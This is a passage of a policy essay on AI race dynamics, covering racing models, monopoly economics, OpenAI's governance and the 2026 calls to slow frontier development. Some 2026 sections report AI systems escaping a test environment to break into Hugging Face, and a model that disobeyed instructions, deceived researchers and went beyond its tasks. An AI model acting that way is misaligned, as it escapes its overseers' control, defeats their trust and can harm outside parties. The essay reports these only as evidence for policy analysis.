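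This history supports the view that belief in a race can create one. Fear of an imagined rival was enough to start the project in earnest, and the project continued after that fear had gone. The fear also made the project start earlier, because Congress would have been much less willing to pay for an unproven weapon in peacetime. The scientists' fear was still reasonable, since Germans had discovered fission and nobody in America in 1941 could rule out a Nazi monopoly on the bomb. Even a small chance of that might have justified the effort.

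The same history provides some of the best evidence for the structural argument. Scientists in Germany, Britain, the Soviet Union, Japan and the United States all began to study a bomb within about two years of the discovery of fission, without needing Szilard to alert them. In Britain, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls worked out in early 1940 that a bomb might need only a small amount of uranium. Most of these governments held back while a bomb was expensive and unproven. After Hiroshima, Stalin ordered a crash programme, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949 with the help of secrets stolen from the Manhattan Project. China's labs responded to GPT-3 and ChatGPT in much the same way, speeding up after others had shown that the technology worked.

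Americans made a similar mistake in the late 1950s, when they feared that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear strategy at the RAND Corporation, wrote that he and his colleagues thought they were again in "a desperate race". In 1961 new intelligence put the Soviet force at four missiles, against about forty American ones. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022) warns against repeating such errors but adds that not all crash programmes for new weapons have been mistaken. Two famous false alarms don't show how often such fears are wrong.

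Outsiders can check on China's labs more easily than the Allies could check on Germany's physicists, because anyone can download and test the best Chinese open-weight models. But these tests measure only what a lab has already built. The Allies took 29 months to discover that Germany had decided not to build a bomb, and a Chinese decision to race for AGI could similarly stay hidden until the resulting models appeared.

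## Would fewer labs have meant less racing?

Without OpenAI, Google might have been the only frontier lab for a few years, since Chinese labs would probably have followed whichever American company led. Most people who regret the race assume that Google would then have developed AI more slowly and carefully. A company without rivals has no need to hurry to beat them, but it may still want profits early or ignore a danger its managers don't believe in.

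Nobody can observe how Google would have behaved without competitors, so several researchers have built mathematical models of labs that choose between speed and safety. The models cannot settle the historical question, but they help show which assumptions are needed to conclude that fewer labs would race less.

### Trading safety for speed

Two years before OpenAI was founded, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) modelled a race in which several teams try to build the first powerful AI and can get ahead by skimping on precautions.

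| Symbol | Meaning | Range |
|---|---|---|
| n | Number of teams | 2 or more |
| c | A team's capability, set by chance | 0 to µ |
| µ | How much skill counts compared with taking risks | Above 0 |
| s | The precautions a team chooses | 0 (none) to 1 (total safety) |
| e | Enmity between teams | 0 (they don't mind who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster) |

Each team's score is its capability, c, minus its precautions, s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The AI then works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e.

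Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. All of them then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its precautions by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than losing to a rival, so it expects to gain εse/µ. But with probability 1/n it would have won anyway, and then it has only made its own AI more dangerous, for an expected loss of ε/n. Teams keep cutting precautions until the gain equals the loss, at s = µ/(en). At this Nash equilibrium, no team can do better by changing its choice alone. The chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least en.

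With µ = 2, the best possible team leads the worst by twice as much as a team can gain by giving up every precaution. The formulas then give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

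More teams make the race more dangerous because each is less likely to win, so it rarely suffers the consequences of its own recklessness. Enmity between teams adds to the danger, since a team that hates losing will take more risks to avoid it.

Adding teams doesn't always raise the chance of disaster. If each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. With µ = 5 and enmity of 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3 per cent with two teams and 1.3 per cent with five.

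For the question about Google, the most important case is a single team. That team has already won, so cutting precautions cannot improve its chance of winning. It therefore chooses total safety, and no disaster ever happens. This result follows from Armstrong and colleagues' assumption that teams have no other reason to take risks. A real monopolist does have other reasons, because tests cost money and delay its profits.

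Judging by the model, ownership can matter more than the number of teams. Google had two AI groups, Google Brain and DeepMind, until 2023. The same shareholders owned both and had little reason to care which succeeded, so enmity between the groups should have been far lower than between Google and OpenAI. In the model, lower enmity always reduces the danger but may not remove it. If each team knows only its own capability, two teams with µ = 2 still run a risk of about 8 per cent as enmity approaches zero.

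### Whether labs should know how close the race is

Surprisingly, teams become more dangerous as they learn more. A team that knows it is weak is unlikely to win by skill, so it takes more risks. When everyone's capability is public, the danger depends on how far ahead the leader is. The runner-up can win only by cutting its precautions below the leader's by more than the gap in capability, and the leader has to cut its own precautions until the runner-up no longer finds that worthwhile. If the gap is Δ, the leader chooses s = Δ/e, where s is its level of precaution and e is how strongly each team objects to a rival winning.

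Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.3 and enmity is 0.5. The leader chooses precautions of 0.6, which leaves a 40 per cent chance of disaster. To overtake it, the runner-up would have to cut its own precautions to 0.3, leaving only a 30 per cent chance that its AI would work safely. Letting the leader win is worth just as much to the runner-up (0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3), so it doesn't try to overtake. A leader with a smaller lead would have to take a larger risk. Teams that don't know the race is close cannot adjust their risk in this way.

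In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) reach nearly the opposite conclusion about secrecy. In their model, two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop AI, while safety research advances at a steady rate. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. When each firm can see the other speeding up, it can respond at once, so neither gains much by speeding up first. If a firm can hide new capabilities until it releases them, it can build a larger lead before its rival reacts, which makes restraint harder to sustain.

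The models differ because Armstrong and colleagues let each team choose its precautions only once, so no team can slow down in response to a rival slowing down. Real labs make this choice repeatedly, which favours Fudenberg and Koh's model. In the older model, not knowing who is ahead also makes teams more cautious only because they judge the odds correctly. But Musk misjudged Google's lead in 2018 and concluded that OpenAI was failing and needed far more money.

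Fudenberg and Koh also find that rivals may restrain each other without a government. To take invented numbers, suppose two firms' profits grow by 10 per cent a year if both go at full speed, and safety research moves half as fast. Slowing to the pace of safety research would reduce that growth by 5 percentage points, so the firms are jointly better off holding back if racing would bring a constant risk of disaster above about 5 per cent a year. They may still race when the risk is somewhat higher than that, because at intermediate levels of danger both racing and holding back can be equilibria. If the danger is low enough, they only race, and if it is high enough, they no longer race without limit.

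Two labs that see a grave danger might move more slowly than a single lab that sees none. This supports the idea that founders' beliefs mattered, since labs can respond only to the danger they recognise.

### What adding a lab does

The economist Li Gan tried to measure how much of the hurry comes from competition. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the period between an AI that can do the work of machine-learning engineers and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, each lab decides what share of its compute to spend on making its AI more capable. Another 5 per cent of its compute goes to safety research, and the lab uses the rest to serve customers.

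A lab that goes faster receives its profits sooner and has a better chance of winning a commercial prize for leading the market. A one-year head start multiplies its odds against a rival by 2.5, so a lab a year ahead of two equal rivals wins the prize 55 per cent of the time. But going faster also gives safety researchers less time to prepare for each more powerful model, and a catastrophe at any lab would wipe out what all of them stood to earn.

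Gan took the main figures from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, not from measurements of real labs. At full speed, three labs each spend half their compute on research, finish in 18 months and together run a 75 per cent risk of catastrophe.

Each lab compares the danger it would avoid by waiting another month with what the delay would cost. It waits only if the month reduces the cumulative hazard (for small values, roughly the probability of catastrophe) by at least

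Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate (how much less a profit is worth if it comes a month later), κ is how strongly the market rewards a head start, and π is the prize's share of everything the labs could earn. With three labs, r = 0.25 per cent, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the threshold is 0.75 per cent for impatience and 7.5 per cent for the prize, or about 8.3 per cent altogether. A single lab, or a rule that set the same research share for every lab, would accept the delay if it cut the hazard by just 0.25 per cent.

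The terms for impatience and for the prize both grow with the number of labs. Impatience grows because each lab ignores the harm it might do to the others, which is two thirds of the loss if three labs face the same catastrophe. The prize term grows because each lab has more rivals to take the prize from.

| Labs | Compute spent on research | Length of the period | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
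| 1, or several under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| 2 | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| 3 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 or 5 | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

The second lab adds far more risk than the third or fourth. Going from one lab to two raises the risk by 47 percentage points, from two to three by 22, and from three to four by only 6. If that pattern is right, preventing Anthropic while leaving Google and OpenAI in place would have reduced the risk much less than preventing every rival to Google. But preventing only Anthropic was much more realistic, because preventing every rival would have required changing many decisions at several companies.

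Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also find that having more firms increases the danger. In their model, firms share a fixed pool of resources, and as the number of firms grows, they move resources from safety to speed. Above a critical number, they keep racing even though each would expect to be better off if nobody reached AGI. Gan instead assumes that every new lab brings its own compute. More labs increase the danger under both assumptions, which makes the finding a little more credible.

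### How much of the danger comes from the contest

If the prize no longer depended on speed, Gan's three labs would cut their research to 0.33 per cent of compute, and the risk would fall from 75 to 12 per cent. A common rule would lower it only slightly further, to 6 per cent. Removing the contest would therefore achieve 91 per cent of the risk reduction that the common rule would.

That figure depends on which cause is removed first. If each lab first has to count all the danger its own research creates, while the contest remains, risk falls to 33 per cent, and removing the contest afterwards closes only the last 39 per cent of the gap. The order matters because the two causes multiply each other. A lab that counts only a third of the danger acts as if every benefit of speed, including the prize, were three times as large. Averaged over both orders, removing the contest closes 65 per cent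 of the gap.

| Risk of catastrophe at full speed | Contest removed first | Contest removed last | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 91% | 39% | 65% |
| 25% | 69% | 20% | 44% |

The size of the prize and the market's response to a head start can matter as much as the number of labs. If customers rewarded a head start half as strongly, three labs would spend 8 per cent of their compute on research and run a 49 per cent risk, slightly lower than the risk with two labs under the original conditions. Three labs whose customers can easily switch could therefore race less than two labs competing for a market that the winner keeps.

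Several of Gan's results depend heavily on assumptions. He assumed the research share of 50 per cent rather than deriving it from the behaviour of real labs, and then chose κ to produce it, so the model cannot be evidence that the contest makes labs go that fast. If the period lasts less than about 13 months, no value of κ produces a stable race at that share. He also assumed in the main version that a new lab adds danger only if it changes how fast the labs go. If each lab instead adds a fixed amount of danger of its own, labs may slow down as the field grows beyond three, although the total risk still rises in every case he calculated.

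The question about Google depends most on beliefs about the danger. Gan's single lab almost stops its research because it thinks that full speed has a 75 per cent chance of destroying everything it owns. In his model, the benefit of waiting is proportional to the cumulative hazard. If a lone lab put the risk at about 4 per cent or less, it would gain so little by waiting that it would spend at least half its compute on research, as three racing labs do. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher put the chance of a very bad outcome at 5 to 10 per cent, only slightly above 4 per cent. Managers who considered the danger science fiction, like those in Manheim's imagined history, would go at full speed even without competitors.

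### Publishing everything

OpenAI's founders originally hoped to share much of their research, and Gan's model provides an unexpected argument for doing so. If every lab immediately published its findings about capabilities, none could get ahead, so speed would no longer help a lab win the prize. Each lab's research would also advance all the labs together. A lab would then weigh the whole increase in danger against its own impatience and choose the same pace as under a common rule.

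This requires labs to publish everything immediately. A lab that published six months late would keep a six-month head start, and one that kept some research private would have a reason to rush that research. Foreign labs could also read the results, a possibility Gan's model leaves out.

The labs in the model also have equal compute, which rules out Karpathy's worry that Google could use OpenAI's published ideas on a far larger scale. Between labs that unequal, publication might have helped the leader without making any lab race less. Google's publication of the transformer did not prevent a race either, because OpenAI published less as its models became more valuable.

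### Google Search and the economics of monopoly

Economists have argued for decades about whether a monopolist innovates more or less than a newcomer. Kenneth Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, showed that a monopolist gains less than a newcomer would from an invention that replaces the monopolist's product, because the monopolist gives up profits that the newcomer never had.

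Suppose, as an invented example, that Google earns $100 billion a year from search. A chatbot would earn $120 billion a year and cost $30 billion a year to develop and run, but it would make search obsolete. Google wouldn't build it if no one else could, because its revenue would rise by only $20 billion a year. A newcomer that could win the whole market would spend the $30 billion to earn $120 billion.

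In *Preemptive Patenting and the Persistence of Monopoly* (1982), Richard Gilbert and David Newbery considered a monopolist that, unlike Arrow's, is not safe from competitors. If a rival gets the new product first, the two companies share the market, and competition lowers their combined profit. The incumbent may then have more to lose than the rival has to gain. In the example, suppose that if a rival built the chatbot, Google's profit would fall to $40 billion and the rival would earn $50 billion.

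| Google's situation | Profit if it builds the chatbot | Profit if it doesn't | Gain from building |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rival can build one | $120 billion | $100 billion | $20 billion |
| A rival will build one otherwise | $120 billion | $40 billion | $80 billion |

Google would now pay up to $80 billion a year to get there first, while the rival would pay at most $50 billion. Google hurries because it expects a rival to enter, even though the technology and its own managers are the same as before.

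Google's behaviour before and after ChatGPT fits these two theories well. It held back its chatbot while no competitor seemed to threaten search, then hurried when one did. But Gilbert and Newbery assumed that whoever came first would get a patent and keep the other out. Google already had a good chatbot and could not stop OpenAI from releasing another. When a head start gives so little protection, an incumbent has less reason to move before a rival does and more reason to wait and copy. In *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly*, Jennifer Reinganum (1983) also showed that when nobody knows who will succeed, an incumbent may invest less than its challenger in an invention that would replace its product, because success would end its existing profits sooner.

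Without rivals, Google would therefore probably have been slow to release a chatbot. Its research might not have slowed as much. Language models also improved search and translation, which Google wanted whether or not it sold a chatbot, and DeepMind was trying to build AGI for reasons unrelated to search. Google might have built up powerful models internally without outsiders knowing what they could do.

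*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that fierce competition should encourage AI companies to prevent many ordinary accidents, because customers prefer reliable products. But competition does little to prevent catastrophes, which are so rare and uncertain that guarding against them wins few customers. If that is right, a monopoly might have produced worse chatbots but taken more care over the largest risks, provided its managers believed those risks were real.

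### If Alphabet took over its rivals

In 2026, people worried about AI risk discussed in an online forum whether forced takeovers would make human extinction less likely. One participant thought it would not help if OpenAI took over Anthropic, because they trusted OpenAI's leaders less than Anthropic's and expected the remaining companies to keep racing. But the participant thought the world would be safer if Google's parent company, Alphabet, took over both, because Alphabet had less commercial need for rapid advances, protected its models better against theft, and would then have far fewer serious competitors.

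Another participant objected that removing even one lab should help. With two labs instead of three, each is one and a half times as likely to win, so it has more to gain from making the outcome safe. Two labs can also reach an agreement more easily than three, and there would be one fewer to remove later. Gan's results support the claim about incentives, since two labs race much less than three in his model.

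The reply was that the number of labs might be misleading if the survivors become stronger. One person compared the labs to snowballs rolling downhill, which slow each other down when they collide, so stopping one may let the other grow larger. A participant who considered Musk's xAI the least cautious lab still thought that a takeover of it might speed up the race, because a more competent company would get its huge supply of processors. Neither Gan nor Armstrong and colleagues include this effect, because in their models a lab's resources disappear along with the lab.

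Others in the discussion thought xAI and Chinese companies drove the race. If so, Alphabet would still have felt threatened after absorbing OpenAI and Anthropic, and by Gilbert and Newbery's reasoning it would have hurried to stay ahead. Alphabet's lack of urgency is a reason to prefer it as the sole leader only if it would have felt secure in that position.

If Google had moved slowly, it might not have remained the only lab for long, either. Shazeer and De Freitas left because the company would not release their chatbot. The more a single lab held back, the more reason its researchers would have had to start another one. Google could have delayed this by paying them well, but not by keeping the transformer secret, because it had already published the design.

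### The danger of one company in control

Even a perfectly careful monopoly would not have satisfied OpenAI's founders, because they feared what Hassabis or Google might do with AGI that worked exactly as its owner intended. The racing models leave out this danger. Armstrong and colleagues count a safe AI as a success whoever builds it, although rivals with high enmity toward the builder may dislike the result.

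Altman still held a version of this view in October 2026. In an interview with the payments entrepreneur John Collison, published as *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence* (Cheeky Pint, 2026), he said he would prefer "a trillion AIs of slightly superhuman intelligence" joining society to one AI with an IQ of a trillion (Parekh, 2026). He reasoned that society is robust because many people cooperate and keep one another in check. He had once worried that AI would tend towards one centralised mind, but now thought teams of AI agents could check and compete with one another.

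Altman's argument is about the number of AIs, not the number of companies. One company could run a trillion copies of a single model, all with the same owner and the same hidden flaws. They would check one another less well than a trillion people do, because people don't all make the same mistake at once. Conversely, several companies might each build one very powerful system. His preference supports having many labs only if the AIs need different owners and training methods to stay independent.

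Altman also thinks that widespread use makes AI safer. In an August 2026 interview, he said he mainly feared that people would lose control of AI and that attempts to prevent this would concentrate power in too few hands. According to Huxiu's *Sam Altman最新访谈* (2026), he favoured releasing systems, reporting accidents and making corrections over trying to foresee every problem inside a closed laboratory. If Google had kept its models to itself, it would have had fewer chances to learn this way. But the method works best for mistakes that people can survive and correct, unlike Gan's catastrophe.

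Someone who fears both accidents and monopoly has to compare the two risks. In Gan's less dangerous scenario, three racing labs run a 25 per cent risk of catastrophe, while a lone lab that recognised the danger would run a risk of about 3.8 per cent. If a lone lab abusing its power would be just as bad as a catastrophe, the lone lab is still safer as long as its chance of doing so is below about 22 per cent. In the more dangerous scenario, that threshold is about 73 per cent. On these numbers, anyone who trusted Google's leaders even moderately would prefer the monopoly, though Musk in 2015 might not have.

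The comparison overstates one benefit of having several labs, because it assumes that their race can't end in a monopoly. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the first team to succeed wins everything. A lab founded to stop one company from controlling AGI might win the race and end up in control itself, after taking more risks to get there. Sutskever and Brockman warned Musk of this in 2017.

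Altman described such an ending to OpenAI's staff in October 2026. The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* reports that one possibility he raised was a single firm that "melts everyone else's GPUs", the processors its rivals need. He called that a very bad outcome and preferred an international regulator like the one for nuclear energy, according to Huxiu's *Sam Altman内部讨论超级智能治理三条路径 并称OpenAI不能主动失去竞争优势* (2026). But he also said OpenAI could not give up its competitive edge while waiting for everyone to agree.

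## Could the labs have stopped competing once they had begun?

Altman's view that OpenAI cannot give up its edge while it waits for others is far from the company's 2018 promise to drop out of the race if the right rival emerged. The change matters because a race can be hard to leave even if it was easy to avoid. In 2015 Musk and Altman could have prevented OpenAI by doing nothing. A lab that wanted to stop in 2026 had investors, thousands of employees and rivals a few months behind, any of whom could make stopping difficult or pointless. Even if the labs could no longer have stopped by then, that is little evidence that they had to start.

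### The promise to step aside

OpenAI published its Charter in April 2018, two months after Musk left. In it, OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development could become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI promised to stop competing with it and start assisting it. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

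OpenAI has never used the clause. Only OpenAI could decide whether the conditions were met, and it would have had to conclude that a rival was both ahead and trustworthy. People founded these labs in large part because they distrusted their rivals. For several years after GPT-3, OpenAI could also reasonably believe that it was ahead and that the clause therefore didn't apply.

The trigger also suits a field with one clear leader. Suppose OpenAI has five rivals and gives each a 30 per cent chance of building AGI within two years. If the chances are independent, there is an 83 per cent chance that at least one rival will succeed, but no single rival passes 50 per cent. The clause is therefore least likely to apply when many labs are close together, which is when slowing down would help most.

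In 2023 OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* still listed the promise, along with the cap on shareholders' returns, among the features meant to give the company good incentives. Euronews (2026) reports that in April 2026 OpenAI published new principles that left the promise out. Altman had written that month that AGI has a "ring of power" that "makes people do crazy things", and that the answer was to share the technology so that nobody held the ring. Someone who believes this has an honest reason to drop the promise, since it would help a single project win. But OpenAI dropped it just when Anthropic had become a plausible beneficiary, as Musk testified that same month that Anthropic was ahead of OpenAI.

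### Five days in November 2023

In November 2023, OpenAI's board briefly considered joining forces with that same rival. A nonprofit board still controlled OpenAI, and its outside directors held no shares. On Friday 17 November, four of its six members, including Sutskever, dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They also removed Brockman as chairman, and he resigned the same day.

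That weekend the directors discussed a merger with Anthropic in which Dario Amodei would have run the combined company. Reuters reported at the time that they had approached him and he had declined both the job and the merger. Sutskever testified in 2025 in Musk's lawsuit that he could not remember which side had proposed it. He said he had been very unhappy about the idea, that the other directors had been more favourable, and that it failed after Anthropic raised practical obstacles. There were many obstacles, including the companies' rival investors. Microsoft had put billions of dollars into OpenAI, and Amazon and Google had recently agreed to put billions into Anthropic.

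On Sunday night the board appointed Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch, as interim chief executive. Two months earlier Shear had publicly called for AI to slow down, writing that if it was moving at a speed of 10, the field should aim for 1 or 2. He ran the leading lab for about two days.

Microsoft offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and anyone who wanted to follow them, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to leave. Many employees had been about to sell shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion, and they stood to lose a lot of money if it collapsed. Investors also pressed for Altman's return. Late on Tuesday the board agreed to take him back, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him lost their seats.

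The dismissal is good evidence that individuals could still act. Four people removed the head of the leading lab in an afternoon, and nobody had the legal power to stop them. The merger talks, which also depended on a handful of people, are the closest that two frontier labs with different owners are known to have come to ending their competition.

But even if Amodei had agreed, there might not have been fewer labs. Most of OpenAI's staff would probably still have gone to Microsoft, which already had rights to OpenAI's technology and could supply the processors. The result could have been a merged OpenAI and Anthropic, a new lab under Altman at Microsoft, and Google. The directors controlled OpenAI, but by 2023 its staff had other places to work and the directors could not make them stay.

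The board does not seem to have been trying to slow AI down, either. OpenAI said in March 2024 that a law firm's review had attributed the affair to a breakdown in trust, not to concern about safety or the pace of development. The directors also barely explained themselves. The episode therefore leaves open whether a board that had a clear safety reason, and was willing to explain it to employees and investors beforehand, could have held out.

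### The calls to slow down in 2026

In 2026 the labs' leaders asked for a slower race. Axios reports that OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment that summer and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and that OpenAI then paused parts of its frontier development. In early September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer".

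On 12 September Amodei published an essay calling for slower progress. Within nine hours, the four biggest labs had endorsed a slower pace, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

The essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), also explains why he had not asked for this before. When people proposed a pause in 2023, he thought, researchers would not have known what to do with the time, because the models were too weak to show how a dangerous system might misbehave. The models of 2026 could deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so there was now plenty to study. He thought that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps:

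1. Each lab gives outside evaluators the same access as employees.
2. Labs in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democracies seek agreements with authoritarian governments.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. The labs have not taken the second step, which is the one that would reduce competition.

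Leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia did sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump published on 29 September. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI, as Hiscott and Hendrycks explain in *AISN #83* (2026). The accord has four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026) lists in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. A lab should monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, have an internal team check that this monitoring works, hire an outside auditor to check it again, and have an independent board committee oversee all of this. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards.

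The White House AI safety accord creates no legal duties and sets no limit on speed, so a lab could follow all of it and still race. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the companies already followed several of its practices. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the matter as settled, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). On the day of the signing, OpenAI also presented a large set of products meant to let AI work more independently.

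### Holding back a model and slowing the field

OpenAI showed restraint with GPT-6.1 Astra. It had planned to release the model in October, but confirmed on 28 September that it would not, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to Ray (2026) in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. Gangwar (2026) writes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that the model had disobeyed instructions, tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks in tests. OpenAI had expected Astra to be a major improvement, so the decision probably cost the company money.

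The field hardly slowed after OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra at the beginning of September and two more models, Sol and Luna, the week before the cancellation. In November it released GPT-6.2 Astra, and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2. Customers who wanted a better model than GPT-6 Astra had to wait about a month longer than OpenAI had planned.

A simple example shows why one lab's restraint has so little effect. Suppose three labs each release a model every three months, staggered so that one comes out each month, and each model is slightly better than any before it. If one lab cancels a release, customers wait two months for the next improvement instead of one, and then monthly improvements resume. To halve the pace, all three labs would have to release a model every six months instead of every three.

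A lab can also keep a model from the public and still use it to build the next one, which matters more now that AI does some of the research. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic therefore said in November it would try waiting 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it to improve later models. If a lab trained such a model every three months and did no research during the wait, each cycle would grow from about 91 days to 105, and progress would slow by 13 per cent. The actual effect must be smaller, because researchers can keep working with older models.

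Anthropic also delayed pretraining, the first stage of building its next model, by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model's parameters from theft and to improve alignment. Amodei called this "very substantial" in a race in which American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. It was a substantial sacrifice for one company, but every leading lab would need about nine such delays to gain one of the extra years he wanted.

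### Investors and employees

Any lab could choose to slow down, but each pays for its next model with money it raises on the strength of the last one. A lab that falls behind may lose customers, then revenue, and then the means to catch up. If all the labs wait equally long, their ranking stays the same and investors lose much less, so a lab can more easily join a common delay than start one.

Investors have tolerated some caution. Anthropic warned prospective shareholders that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to Basu, and still went public in November. Less than two weeks later, Amodei disclosed the six-week delay. Altman postponed OpenAI's stock market listing until the company could "make confident safety decisions", though OpenAI was reportedly also seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, who also want returns. None of these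 choices shows how shareholders would react if a lab gave up its place among the leaders.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Amodei called for a slower race while his own company was winning it. A common speed limit could protect the leader's position. Altman and Musk, whose companies were behind, still responded favourably, which counts slightly against the suspicion that the proposal was self-serving, but they gave up nothing by agreeing. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, observed that technology companies have often said one thing in public and paid lobbyists to do the opposite. He cited OpenAI's efforts in several states to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory outside audits.

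Employees can push a lab to continue or to stop. In 2023 OpenAI's employees threatened to leave, which led the board to reinstate Sam Altman, a chief executive who wanted to keep building. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic because he thought it and OpenAI were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". One resignation cannot stop a lab, but the 2023 threat showed that several hundred could.

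Amodei thinks competition for staff can encourage responsible practices. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices had attracted them. He says those companies nearly always became more interested in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top", but admits that it works best for a lab in the lead and that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

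Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the strategy fails because of this concession. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he argues that Anthropic's racing leads others to race and that the safety standards it spreads are still far too low. He also suspects that some recruits praise a practice to fit in. The mechanism probably works for measures that require little sacrifice from a lab, such as publishing test results, but it is much less likely to lead a lab to accept second place.

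### Competition law

American law forbids competitors to make agreements that restrain trade. A promise between rivals to delay their products is close to the textbook example, even if they have good reasons. Amodei therefore wants the government to grant a waiver, according to Constantin's *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (2026). ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for a law or an exemption before working on safety.

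Both can be right because they mean different things. Kitson (2026) notes in *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had already been cooperating on safety for weeks. Each lab can also decide on its own to admit evaluators or delay a model. The legal risk begins when the labs agree on how fast they may all develop AI.

Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a "ruse". There is precedent for suspecting that an agreement to go slowly could serve the companies at the public's expense. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of using a joint programme on pollution controls to delay installing them, and the companies settled.

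A law that set the same limit for every lab would avoid the competition-law problem, because the labs would not have to agree on anything. But Congress has passed no such law. *The Clause That Can't Fire* (Herbst, 2026) cites an Axios report that executives at the leading labs privately believe no regulation can pass until after a catastrophe, most likely a huge cyberattack. If they are right, competition law is a smaller obstacle than the lack of political will.

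### Checking what rivals do

Fudenberg and Koh's model implies that even labs willing to stop competing need to know whether the others are keeping their word. Amodei considers outside evaluators the key to knowing this, and compares them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. An evaluator with an office, a badge and a company laptop could see whether a lab had started a training run it had promised to delay.

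Deciding what an evaluator should measure is harder. Anthropic and OpenAI share data on how fast their models are improving, but disagree about how to measure the speed and when to slow down, according to Euronews' *Can OpenAI and Anthropic agree on when to slow down AI?* (2026). A limit on how much AI may contribute to its own development is harder to verify than a six-week delay, because researchers would first have to agree on how much of an improvement came from the AI.

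Stopping would be harder between countries than within one, even if China were willing to pause. Amodei thinks governments could most easily ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. He expects a common system of tests before release to be harder, and a speed limit on self-improving AI harder still. He compares the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles. The United States and the Soviet Union could count each other's missile silos in satellite photographs, but a photograph of a data centre cannot show whether the processors inside are serving customers or training a forbidden model.

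### Technologies that people held back

Katja Grace, a researcher who studies the future of AI, argued in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) that people worried about the technology had given up too easily on slowing it down. She listed many valuable technologies that people have restricted or barely pursued, including nuclear power, some medical research and human cloning. She also questioned how much developers would gain from AI. She argued that a machine likely to kill its owner is worth nothing to them, so people who race to build one may have misjudged their interests.

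The best-known case of scientists restraining themselves began in July 1974. Biologists had just learned to join DNA from different organisms, and eleven of them, led by Paul Berg, published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to put off certain experiments. These included giving bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance. Scientists appear to have complied. In February 1975 about 140 of them met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume, with precautions that matched the danger.

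This pause lasted seven months and covered only some experiments, and competition soon returned. In 1978 a Harvard group and the start-up Genentech were both trying to make human insulin in bacteria. The Harvard group was using natural human DNA, so federal safety rules forced it to fly to a high-security laboratory in England. Genentech made the insulin first, using DNA that chemists had built from scratch, which the rules did not cover. An AI agreement that bound only some labs could similarly affect which lab wins without slowing the race.

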